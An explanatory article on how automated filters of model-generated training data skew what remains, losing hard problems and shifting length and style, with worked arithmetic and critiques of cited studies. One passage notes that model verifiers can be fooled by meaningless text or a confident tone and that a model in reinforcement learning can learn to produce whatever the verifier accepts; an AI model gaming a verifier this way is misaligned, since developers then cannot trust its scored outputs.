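# Selection biases introduced by automated filtering of generated training data

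## What a filter does to a generated dataset

Large language models learn partly from text written by other language models, called generated or synthetic data. This text replaces examples that people would otherwise write or label by hand, and it is cheap enough to produce by the hundred thousand. It also contains errors, repetitions and responses that miss the point of the prompt, so before training, developers run it through filters, which are automatic rules or models that keep or discard each example.

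A filter that removes bad examples also changes the mix of those that remain. If it rejects hard problems more often than easy ones, the model is trained on a smaller share of hard problems than the developer intended. This is selection bias, a difference between the kept data and the intended data that arises because the chance of acceptance depends on the kind of example. Even a perfectly accurate check on answers has this effect whenever the generating model gets hard problems wrong more often than easy ones.

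### From prompts to a training set

In a typical pipeline, a language model writes prompts, which are the questions or instructions the trained model should learn to respond to. The same model or a stronger one generates one or more responses to each prompt, and filters remove some of the results. The developer then fine-tunes an existing model on the rest, which means continuing its training on this smaller, more specific dataset.

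In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) built such a pipeline to keep later fine-tuning on other tasks from eroding a model's safety training. Their model wrote safety-related queries and answered them. The team then dropped queries that had very high or very low perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model), nearly duplicated others, or had little connection to a list of safety topics. A guardrail model, which flags unsafe text, checked the answers. The surviving examples made up a tenth of the later fine-tuning data.

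The common filters fall into six families:

- Correctness checks use a verifier, a program or model that compares an answer with a reference or runs generated code against tests.
- Score thresholds keep a response if a judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses) or a reward model (a model trained on preference data to give a response a number) rates it highly enough.
- Perplexity thresholds drop text that a language model finds too surprising, too predictable, or either.
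- Agreement filters keep an example only if several judges, or several sampled answers, agree.
- Safety classifiers remove prompts or responses that they flag as harmful.
- Near-duplicate removal deletes examples that closely repeat others in wording or meaning.

Developers also select prompts by difficulty. They usually measure it by the pass rate, which is the share of a model's sampled responses that pass the verifier. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes a pool of 200,000 checkable examples, with difficulty graded over five responses per prompt. The reasoning stage of training used 8,000 of these examples, all of medium difficulty.

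Most pipelines chain several filters. A sample configuration in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for such pipelines, first checks that the source document supports each answer and then applies a reward score, both with a threshold of 0.7. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports the count after every stage: 1,200 generated tasks fell to 1,119, then 1,106, then 912, or 76% of the original set. That percentage is useful for budgeting, but it doesn't show whether the 288 removed tasks resembled the rest.

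### Why developers filter at all

The most obvious reason to filter generated data is that it has faults. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) lists semantic errors, artifacts, missing variation and drift from the data the developer wanted. A filter can directly remove examples with the first two faults, which matters because a model trained on wrong answers may learn to give them.

There is also a theoretical argument, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set out. Let $X$ be the task, $D$ the data and $Z$ the trained model. If training uses nothing except $D$, then the information that $Z$ holds about $X$ cannot exceed the information already in $D$, because no computation on data can add knowledge of the source behind it. A model that trains on its own unselected output therefore has nothing new to learn about the task. A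 verifier supplies an outside signal $S$, and the ceiling rises:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

The last term is whatever the verifier adds beyond the data. On this account, random sampling provides variety and the filter provides the information, so a filter that left the distribution unchanged would be worthless. The signal has to come from outside. In the same paper, a judge trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts accepted fewer and fewer responses until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the responses it judged never changed.

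Filtering has measured benefits, but they are uneven. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on every recorded attempt at a set of command-line tasks with training only on the attempts that passed a verifier. On the simpler tasks, the filter cut 35,100 records to 25,400, and the trained model scored 56.4 instead of 56.0, which is no real difference. On the harder tasks, the filter cut 7,100 records to 3,500, and the score rose from 53.2 to 55.4. The paper reports a spread of two to three points for each score, so the second gain is only suggestive. Still, matching or beating the full set with fewer records is a good reason to filter.

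The gain from filtering can also depend on the test problems. *SPARQ* (2025) varied the filter while holding the generation method fixed. Selecting for quality alone worked better than selecting for diversity alone on problems like those in training, but worse on unfamiliar problems.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the generator produces example $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and let the acceptance rate $a(x)$ be the probability that the filter keeps it. The kept data then follow the distribution

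$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{E[a]}$$

Here $E[a]$ is the average acceptance rate over everything generated, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives this expression for any generator whose output passes through an accept-or-reject step.

Now take any measurable feature $f(x)$, such as length, difficulty, or whether the response contains a hedge. Its average before filtering is $E[f]$. Its average afterwards is the sum of $f(x)\,p(x)\,a(x)/E[a]$ over all examples, which equals $E[fa]/E[a]$. Subtracting one from the other gives the shift:

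$$\frac{E[fa]}{E[a]} - E[f] = \frac{E[fa] - E[f]\,E[a]}{E[a]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,a)}{E[a]}$$

The covariance measures how much the feature and the acceptance rate vary together. If the filter accepts longer responses less often, the average length falls, even if it has no rule about length and its designer never considered length.

The identity is old and appears in several fields. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it step by step for evolution, with an organism's fitness in place of the acceptance rate, and quotes George Price's remark that the mathematics covers "selection in general". Survey statisticians use a version for people who decline to answer. Schnell and Klingwort (2023), in *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys*, write the resulting error as a correlation times two standard deviations, divided by the average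 response rate. For a filter, the shift is therefore large when acceptance correlates strongly with the feature, both vary widely, and the filter keeps only a small share of the data.

For example, a generator writes 1,000 responses, 500 to easy prompts and 500 to hard ones. The filter accepts 90% of the easy group and 10% of the hard group, so it keeps 450 easy responses and 50 hard ones. The overall acceptance rate of 50% looks unremarkable, but the hard share has fallen from 50% to 10%. The formula gives the same result. With $f = 1$ for hard and $0$ for easy, $E[fa]$ is 0.05 and $E[f]\,E[a]$ is 0.25, so the covariance is −0.20. Dividing by the acceptance rate of 0.5 gives a shift of −0.40.

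Published counts show a milder form of the same effect. In *Terminal-Universe*, the verifier passed about 72% of attempts at simpler tasks and 49% of attempts at harder ones. If the team had pooled the two sets, filtering would have reduced the harder tasks' share of the records from roughly 17% to 12%.

Since $a(x)$ never exceeds one, the formula also implies that no kind of example can grow in share by more than a factor of $1/E[a]$. A filter that keeps half the data can therefore at most double the share of any kind of example. But a kind of example with an acceptance rate of zero disappears, and no later weighting of the kept examples can bring it back.

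Small differences in retention rates compound when filters are applied in sequence. Suppose a tenth of the examples are unusual in some way, and each of three stages keeps 95% of the ordinary examples and 80% of the unusual ones. After all three stages, 86% of the ordinary examples remain, but only 51% of the unusual ones, so the unusual share of the dataset falls from 10% to about 6%.

A filter can narrow a dataset without changing its average. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a rule that samples at least four responses to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if at least two succeed and at least two fail. The rule removes both the easiest and the hardest prompts, so if the original pool was balanced, the range of difficulty shrinks sharply while the average stays the same. This change shows up in the covariance identity only with a suitable feature, such as the squared distance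 from the average. Chance also affects which prompts survive. With exactly four samples, a prompt with a true success rate of 50% survives 37.5% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 10% survives about 5% of the time.

A filter's effect also depends on whether it compares responses with each other or with a fixed threshold. In this field, rejection sampling usually means generating several responses to a prompt and keeping those that pass a check. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many papers use the term for best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the top-scoring one. A response that outscores a fraction $F$ of the other possible responses is then kept with probability $F^{n-1}$. With eight draws, that is 48% for a response at the 90th percentile and under 1% for a median one, so best-of-n selects strongly for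 whatever the score rewards. It does not change the mix of easy and hard prompts, because every prompt keeps exactly one response. A fixed threshold applied to the same responses could remove some prompts entirely.

### When the shift is the purpose

Bias is measured against the data the developer intended to have, which may be far from the raw output, so not every shift caused by a filter is bias. In classical statistics, rejection sampling uses a filter to correct a distribution. If $q(x)$ is the target distribution and $p(x)$ is the generator's, accepting each example with probability proportional to $q(x)/p(x)$ makes the kept examples follow $q$ exactly. Very few examples may survive when the two distributions differ a lot.

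*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses a roughly similar method in practice. Its length filter discards generated responses so that the distribution of their lengths matches that of a human-written dataset. For general helpfulness data, the average length fell from 227 to 180 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Acceptance correlates with length here by design, but most filters have no target of this kind. A verifier, for example, checks whether answers are correct but has no rule for how many hard problems the finished dataset should contain.

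When a pipeline also edits examples, the simple identity is incomplete. The full Price equation has a second term, $E[a\,\Delta f]/E[a]$, for changes in the examples themselves. This term is zero for a filter that only keeps or discards examples, but not for *GR-SAP*, where the team rewrote answers that the guardrail flagged. Fang and colleagues report that rewriting these examples gave better safety results than excluding them. Unsafe answers typically made up less than a tenth of the generated set, so exclusion would have entirely removed an already small group.

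### What ends up among the discards

An example may fail because it is wrong, meaning that its answer is false, its code crashes, or it ignores the prompt. The filter is meant to reject such examples, but doing so still changes the mix of examples in the dataset. In the 1,000-response example, every rejection could be correct. If so, loosening the filter would only let errors in, and the shortage of hard examples is a problem with the generator.

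Or the filter may have been wrong. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that rule-based verifiers can reject answers equivalent to the reference, as might happen when a response gives 1/2 and the answer key has 0.5. They therefore treat correctness as relative to a particular verifier, and recommend that dataset releases state which version of the verifier was used.

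A third group of rejected examples is sound but unusual. The filter applied its rule correctly, but the rule was only a proxy for quality. For example, high perplexity often indicates garbled text, but it can also indicate a dialect, an unfamiliar notation or a specialist subject. A threshold on perplexity alone removes all of these.

Even a modest error rate among rejections can remove most of the sound responses in a scarce category. In the worked example, the filter discards 450 hard responses and 50 easy ones. Suppose that 80% of the discarded hard responses were wrong and 20% were sound. The filter then discarded 90 sound hard responses and kept at most 50, so it lost at least 64% of the sound hard responses it was given.

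### Hard, ambiguous and rare examples

People often call the examples that filters remove "hard", but the word conflates difficulty, ambiguity and rarity, which call for different treatment. In the strict sense, a hard example has a right answer that the model seldom reaches. Difficulty therefore depends on both the problem and the model. The primer by Li and colleagues notes that one problem can be out of reach for one model, useful for a second and already mastered by a third. Competent judges can reasonably disagree about an ambiguous example. A rare example is uncommon but may be easy.

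Some examples are often rare before any filter runs, because the generator seldom produces them. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, studied data that teaches models to call software functions, and observed that generated requests cluster on a few common values. For example, a generator asked for queries about share prices will tend to use Apple's ticker symbol repeatedly. A request for an obscure company's price has the same structure and needs no extra reasoning. They conjecture that a model may still fail on it without a lookup tool, in which case a rare example would appear to be a hard one.

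Ambiguous queries can also be mislabeled as difficult. Fang and colleagues label a query "difficult" when the model's answer to it was unsafe. In their example, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel. Many thoughtful people would find that answer acceptable. Reasonable policies seem to differ on this query, which makes it unlike a hard problem with a known solution. The guardrail's label reflects only one of those policies and doesn't record the disagreement.

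A low pass rate can have several causes, and distinguishing them requires information from outside the filter. If a model passes a check on a quarter of its attempts, the prompt may be a difficult proof, a question with four defensible readings of which the answer key accepts only one, or a simple query about a subject the model has rarely seen. A more capable model should do better on the proof but may do no better on the ambiguous question, on which several independent judges would still disagree after careful thought. Counting how often the unfamiliar subject appears in real users' requests would show whether it is rare in the world or only in the generated data.

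## Correctness checks and the loss of hard problems

A correctness check can keep a problem only if the generating model solves it at least once. How many hard problems disappear depends on how many responses the developer samples and how often the verifier rejects correct answers.

### Why rejection sampling favors easy prompts

In rejection sampling on problems with known answers, the model generates $k$ responses to each prompt, and a program discards those whose final answer doesn't match the reference. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) still defines the method this way, two years after *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined its biases. *DART-Math* attributes the main bias to the fact that pipelines typically draw the same number of responses for every prompt, although correct responses to hard prompts are much rarer.

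Let $p$ be the pass rate of a prompt. If the samples are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the prompt keeps at least one response with probability

$$P(\text{prompt survives}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The table applies this to an easy prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 and a hard one with a pass rate of 0.1. The last two columns give $kp$, the average number of responses each prompt contributes to the dataset.

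| Samples per prompt | Easy prompt survives | Hard prompt survives | Responses kept, easy | Responses kept, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 34% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 81% | 14.4 | 1.6 |

More sampling recovers most of the hard prompts but doesn't change the mix of responses. The easy prompt contributes nine times as many kept responses as the hard one at every value of $k$. If the pool has equal numbers of both kinds, hard prompts supply 10% of the kept responses, as in the earlier 1,000-response example, whether the developer samples each prompt once or sixteen times. A developer who counts only the prompts with at least one correct response would see a large improvement that the training data barely reflect.

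If the developer keeps at most one response per prompt, the hard share of the dataset instead rises from 10% with one sample per prompt to 26% with four and 45% with sixteen. The number of prompts that survived is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the limit on responses per prompt.

The number of samples needed to keep a prompt rises steeply as its pass rate falls. For a 95% chance of keeping the prompt, a developer needs two samples at a pass rate of 0.9, 29 at 0.1 and 299 at 0.01.

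The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using it with a group's average pass rate overestimates the share of prompts recovered. Suppose a set of hard prompts has an average pass rate of 10%, but the model solves half of them 20% of the time and the other half never. Sixteen samples then recover 97% of the first half and none of the second, which is 49% overall instead of the 81% calculated from the average.

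### Missing problems in mathematical datasets

The most detailed measurements of this loss date from 2024 and concern models that are now old. Tong and colleagues examined the responses to MATH problems in MetaMathQA, a dataset of mathematical training examples generated with GPT-3.5. MATH is a collection of competition problems that people graded from Level 1 to Level 5. Level 5 was the largest group among the original problems, but after rejection sampling, the number of Level 5 problems with any generated response had fallen by 51.1%.

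The 51.1% figure is a relative fall in the number of Level 5 problems. Tong and colleagues once describe it as a decrease in the "proportion" of Level 5 queries, which could suggest a drop of 51.1 percentage points, but elsewhere they explain that 51.1% of the Level 5 problems received no new response. The Level 5 share of the surviving problems must have fallen by less than 51.1%, because the total number of problems shrank too.

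Level 5 started with the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the responses, the smallest share of any level. The bias was milder on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because the model could solve most of them.

More attempts would probably have produced correct answers to many of the lost problems. Tong and colleagues tested DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model specialized in mathematics, on 500 MATH test problems. With more than 100 attempts per problem, it produced a correct final answer at least once for 90% of them. Some of those answers may have been lucky, since a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but this result is why their paper proposes sampling hard prompts more heavily.

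Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied models that train repeatedly on their own filtered answers. In their basic setup, a model generated eight solutions to each of 10,000 mathematical problems. The team kept the correct solutions, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to generate solutions for the next round. They use "tail narrowing" to mean the gradual disappearance from the training data of problems that the model rarely solves.

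To measure the imbalance, Ding and colleagues compared the self-generated data with the original training data on difficulty, length and perplexity. The generated data had a smaller share of difficult problems, shorter responses and fewer high-perplexity texts. The researchers also state that the imbalance grows with every round, which they illustrate with a narrowing bell curve, but they did not break down their measurements by round. Their comparison is good evidence that the generated data are narrower, but much weaker evidence about how quickly they narrow.

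Their counts of solved problems are more informative about the hard problems that filtering loses. With eight samples per problem, the share of problems solved ranged from 52.6% for Llama 2 7B to 79.8% for DeepSeekMath 7B. Resampling the poorly solved problems up to 128 times raised these figures to 80.7% and 92.2%. For Llama 2, this took about seven times as many samples in total.

The survival formula helps explain why the gain took so many samples. If every problem had the same pass rate, and eight samples solved 52.6% of them, then 64 samples should have solved more than 99%. Llama 2 reached 77.1% when the team resampled hard problems up to 64 times. A large minority of the problems must have had pass rates far below the average, and a fixed sampling limit removes those problems first.

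### Round-trip filtering

A similar loss appeared earlier in reading comprehension. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (Puri, Spring and colleagues, 2020) used a filter that checks questions with another model instead of an external answer key. One model picks a phrase in a paragraph as the answer, another writes a question for it, and a third tries to answer that question from the paragraph. This round-trip filter keeps the question only if the third model returns the original phrase.

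In one experiment, Puri and colleagues used a model to generate 42,472 questions for answers that people had chosen for SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. The filter kept 24,310 of the questions, or 57%. The researchers concluded that the filter was discarding questions attached to "perfectly good answers". But a good answer can still be paired with a badly written question, and they did not count how many of the discarded questions were sound. Therefore, at most 43% of the generated questions were sound ones that the filter discarded.

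The filter also caught real faults. When a model also chose the answers, the acceptance rate fell to 41%, and training on the questions that passed worked much better than training on all of them.

The questions that are too hard to pass a round-trip test vary with the model that answers them. When Puri and colleagues generated two questions per answer to reduce the loss, a filter model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) accepted 47,772 questions, while one with 345 million accepted 34,341. They suggest that the larger model could answer more questions correctly and so let more valid ones through. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the public BERT-Large model, which is about as big as the smaller filter, accepted 45,888.

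### Recent pipelines for agents and reasoning

Since 2025, developers have applied the same kind of selection to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The filter accepts or rejects a trajectory, the record of one attempt's actions and their results. Harder tasks had a lower pass rate in *Terminal-Universe*, and *DeNovoSWE* (2026) found the same pattern in a more demanding setting, where an agent must write an entire software repository from scratch. Average trajectory scores fell as estimated difficulty rose, so a single score threshold would have removed a disproportionate share of the hard tasks. The team instead lowered the threshold for harder tasks.

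Other pipelines remove the hardest prompts on purpose. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) keeps problems with a measured pass rate above zero and no higher than 0.8. The rule is for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and learns from the reward each one receives. If every response to a problem fails, the usual methods have no difference in reward to learn from, so dropping such problems saves computation. But whether a problem's measured pass rate is zero depends on how many responses are sampled as well as on the problem itself.

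*SlimSearcher* (2026) ran a web-search agent four times on each query and kept only queries with at least one success and one failure, to remove trivial and impossible tasks. A query with pass rate $p$ survives this rule with probability $1-(1-p)^4-p^4$, which is 88% at a pass rate of 0.5, 34% at 0.1 and 8% at 0.02. If the agent succeeds on a difficult query one time in ten, it will fail all four runs about 66% of the time, and the rule will then discard the query as impossible.

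Screening can also remove useful hard tasks when the screening model is weaker than the model that generates the training data. *Vela* (2026) has a 35-billion-parameter model answer each task four times with extended reasoning turned off, and keeps tasks with a mean score between 0.2 and 0.8. For one of its datasets, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model with extended reasoning then generates the training examples, and this model may be able to solve tasks that were too hard for the smaller one. About 75,000 of 100,000 tasks remained after this screening and a check on the generated trajectories. That total doesn't separate the tasks that were too easy from those that were too hard, so it doesn't show how many useful hard tasks were lost.

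Correctness filters also remove information about the hard problems that remain in the data. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* examined math problems on which a model produced both correct and incorrect attempts. Sometimes the wrong answers varied widely, and sometimes they converged on a particular mistake, which suggests a persistent misconception. Keeping only the correct attempts erases that difference. For agents, Li and colleagues warn that keeping only clean successes can omit the failed actions, retries and recoveries from which a model could learn to correct its mistakes. These are presumably more common in difficult tasks.

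### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

So far, a failed check has meant a wrong answer. In practice, the measured pass rate also depends on the verifier. Let $c$ be the probability that a response is correct, $r$ the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, and $f$ the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. Then

$$p = c(1-r)+(1-c)f$$

False rejections lower $p$ and make a prompt look harder than it is. They often happen because a correct answer is in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a rule-based checker that rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. *TinyV* (2025) lists even smaller differences that can cause a rejection, such as an extra space in a formula or a plus sign before an infinity symbol.

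Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how common such errors are. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical datasets, generated responses with several models, and used GPT-4o to label which responses matched the reference answer. Its labels agreed closely with human ones. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three widely used rule-based checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers.

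Error rates from different papers often have different denominators. The noisy-rewards paper reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 responses to MATH problems, or 10.4%. Those 500 include responses that were wrong, so the share of correct responses rejected must have been at least as high. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. An audit like this shows how many correct responses a filter discards, but calculating the false-rejection rate $r$ also requires a count of the correct responses that passed.

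Much of the error comes from how developers set up a checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which four configurations of common mathematical checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were provably equivalent to the reference. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that four checkers produced different distributions of correct answers per problem from the same set of generated solutions. Changing the checker can therefore move a problem from "medium" to "hard".

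The reference answer may also be wrong, in which case the filter rejects correct responses and keeps those that reproduce the error. A better comparison rule won't fix this. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, were faulty.

### Do false rejections rise with difficulty?

The link with answer format is well established. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared verifiers on 50,000 answers from many subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker built for mathematics accepted only 22.2% of them, while a model trained for verification accepted 78.7%. Gemini can make mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. False rejections were most common when the answer was a list or a piece of text. They were also more of a problem in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms,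 than in economics, where more questions were multiple-choice. A correctness filter can therefore reduce a subject's share of the data simply because that subject's answers are hard to compare.

Evidence on difficulty is less direct. Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct answers that rules accepted fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, the most challenging of their mathematical datasets, and also fell as the models generating the responses became more capable. They attribute the drop with more capable models to complex problems that only those models can solve, whose answers are harder for rules to match. But hard problems often have longer and less standard answers, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of format. Acceptance fell below 60% on a general science dataset, which suggests that format can matter more than difficulty.

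In Gupta and Joshi's survey, false rejections rose most clearly with problem difficulty when a verifier judged solutions without a reference answer. It wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. This kind of verifier has to do much of the mathematics itself, so its errors should depend more on difficulty than those of a checker with an answer key. Other correctness filters may therefore not show the same pattern.

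Where the gradient exists, it adds to the loss of hard problems from rejection sampling. If a model answers a hard prompt correctly 10% of the time, and the verifier rejects 49% of correct responses and accepts no incorrect ones, the measured pass rate is 5.1%. If the verifier's errors are independent, these rejections lower the chance that the prompt survives from 34% to 19% with four samples and from 81% to 57% with sixteen.

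Checker errors often cluster on particular prompts. A checker that can't parse the form of a reference answer will tend to reject correct responses to that prompt repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verification failures across eight responses to the same prompt. Zero would mean the failures were independent, though the difficulty of the prompt may explain part of the correlation.

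*VerifierBench* (2026) found a more extreme pattern in verifiers that language models had written for agent tasks. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task, including the correct ones. In one batch, about a third of the 222 generated verifiers rejected everything. A task with such a verifier has an effective pass rate of zero, which makes it look the same as a task that is too hard, and filtering removes it from the training data no matter how capable the agent is or how many attempts it makes.

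### Wrong answers that pass

Replacing the rules with a language model can recover correct answers in unusual forms, but it also lets wrong answers through. In the noisy-rewards comparison, a model verifier wrongly accepted 168 of the 500 responses, while the rule-based checker wrongly accepted none. In one solution the model verifier accepted, the original sum was copied incorrectly. The model verifier also wrongly rejected 81 responses, more than the rule-based checker did.

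Huang and colleagues found that meaningless text, formatting marks or a confident explanation could lead many model verifiers to accept a wrong answer. Verifiers that write out reasoning before their verdict were generally more vulnerable than those that return a verdict directly, and larger models were not reliably safe. The danger is greatest in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to produce whatever the verifier accepts. A one-time filter doesn't create that feedback, but it can still let through responses that only look like good solutions.

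Test suites, like model verifiers, can produce false acceptances, because a suite may omit the case on which a program fails. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the samples that a more extensive test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the more extensive suite had falsely rejected the rest.

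False acceptances can conceal the shortage of hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 10% of incorrect ones. For prompts that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, the verifier keeps 91% of responses, and about 1% of those are wrong. For prompts that the model answers correctly 10% of the time, it keeps 19%, and nearly half of those are wrong. If the data has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the hard ones supply 17% of the kept responses, compared with 10% under a verifier that makes no errors. This looks like better coverage of hard problems, but the increase comes entirely from wrong answers.

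## How filters change length, tone and style

Correctness checks usually reduce the average length of worked solutions in a dataset, because they tend to remove hard problems, which need longer reasoning. Filters that score responses tend to raise it, because reward models and judges often rate longer answers higher. Many of them also favor certain formatting and a confident tone.

### Correct answers tend to be shorter

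In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a large loss of long reasoning. They wanted to make reasoning models less wordy, because these models write a long trace of working before they answer, often far longer than an easy problem needs. The team had such a model solve about 1,000 challenging problems and split each trace into episodes at phrases like "wait" or "hold on". They then gave an ordinary instruction-following model the problem plus the first few episodes, and looked for the fewest episodes that led it to the right answer.

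The number of reasoning episodes the ordinary model needed to succeed determined how much reasoning the training example kept. If the model needed none, a short remark replaced the reasoning. If it needed a few, the example kept only those. If it never succeeded, the example kept the whole trace. The median reasoning length was 2 tokens in the first group, 215 in the second and 14,894 in the third.

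This procedure does not require the reasoning model's own answer to be correct. To test the effect of such a requirement, Fan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on only the 421 traces that ended in a correct answer. They report that the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300, because the filter mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the model trained on the filtered data scored 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for the model trained on all the data. On HMMT25, another set of 30, the scores were 33.3% and 53.3%.

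The reported fall in spread is uncertain. Lengths between zero and some maximum can have a standard deviation of at most half that maximum, so a standard deviation of 36,300 tokens requires at least one trace of more than 72,000 tokens. Training was limited to 32,768 tokens, so the model cannot have trained on the longest traces in full. The caption of the chart showing the two figures also describes a different comparison, between the Hint Tuning data and traces from DeepSeek. The direction of the change is still plausible. Fan and colleagues found that correct answers took fewer tokens than incorrect ones in every model they tested, which fits the shorter solutions in Ding and colleagues' self-generated data.

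The filtered set was also less than half the size of the full one, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy. Fan and colleagues did not train on a random sample of 421 traces, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of filtering. The closest evidence is their test of sample size on a different model and an earlier set of competition problems. Accuracy in that test was 50.0% with 200 examples, 50.0% with 500, 46.7% with 800, 52.5% with 1,000 and 51.6% with 2,000. If the first model responds to sample size in the same way, having fewer examples would explain two or three points of the 6.7-point fall on AIME25.

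Noise is a bigger problem. A fall of 6.7 points on AIME25 is two problems out of 30. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that they come from one sampled answer per problem, although the stated protocol averages sixteen. If so, and if the two runs are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 13 points, so even the 20-point fall on HMMT25 is less than two standard errors.

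The paper's main results give more reason to doubt that filtering hurt the model. What appears to be the same model trained on the full data scored 59.4% on AIME25 and 32.7% on HMMT25, and the filtered model scored almost the same on HMMT25, at 33.3%. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a correctness filter removes long traces, but weak evidence that losing them made the model worse. Any harm may also have come from losing the hard problems, because the filter removed both at once.

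### Token caps

Developers also limit length directly, by discarding text above a certain number of tokens or by stopping generation there. In *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model rewords unlabeled test questions and trains on the results. The pipeline drops reworded questions longer than 1,024 tokens and limits responses to 3,072 tokens.

The limit on response length probably matters more, because a solution that stops before its final answer will normally fail a correctness check. Bai and colleagues list scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small reasoning model, of 60.1% on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH collection, and 10.0% on the much harder AIME24. Fan and colleagues allowed the same model 32,768 tokens and measured 92.6% on MATH500 and 53.8% on AIME24.

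The two teams' settings differ in other ways, but if the 3,072-token limit applied to this model too, it is probably the main reason for the gap. With the higher limit, the model's responses averaged about 4,100 tokens on MATH500 and 13,000 on AIME24, the harder set. With the lower limit, its scores were 35% lower on MATH500 and 81% lower on AIME24, in relative terms. A token cap can therefore remove hard problems from a dataset.

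A length limit also changes which solutions remain for the problems that survive filtering. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and half of its correct solutions exceed the limit. The measured pass rate falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance that at least one of four samples passes falls from 94% to 68%. Every solution that passes comes from the shorter half of the correct ones, so the dataset understates how much work the problem usually takes. Developers can detect this fairly easily by counting how many responses reach the limit, and can raise it if many do.

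### Reward models that favor longer answers

A reward model learns from preference pairs, and in most collections of these the preferred response is longer on average. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted the words in four large datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Words in preferred response | Words in other response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed sources | 167 | 140 | 19% |
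| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

A reward model trained on such data can do fairly well by learning to favor length, even if the longer responses were preferred for other reasons. These averages don't prove that length caused the preference. The gap is smallest in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specific questions like these reduce the influence of superficial features.

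Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model on 30,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and tested it on pairs it had not seen. The model agreed with the label 80.7% of the time when the preferred response was the longer one, but only 56.9% of the time when it was the shorter one, which is not much better than guessing. A second reward model, built on Gemma2-9B, agreed only 47.6% of the time when the shorter response was preferred.

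Such a model exaggerates the preference in its training data. The longer response was the preferred one in 58% of the test pairs. From the two accuracy figures, the first reward model must have picked the longer response in about 65% of them, ignoring pairs of equal length:

$$0.58 \times 0.807 + 0.42 \times (1 - 0.569) \approx 0.65$$

Zhao and colleagues then corrected the reward model for length. By the same calculation, the corrected model picks the longer response about 57% of the time, close to the rate in the labels.

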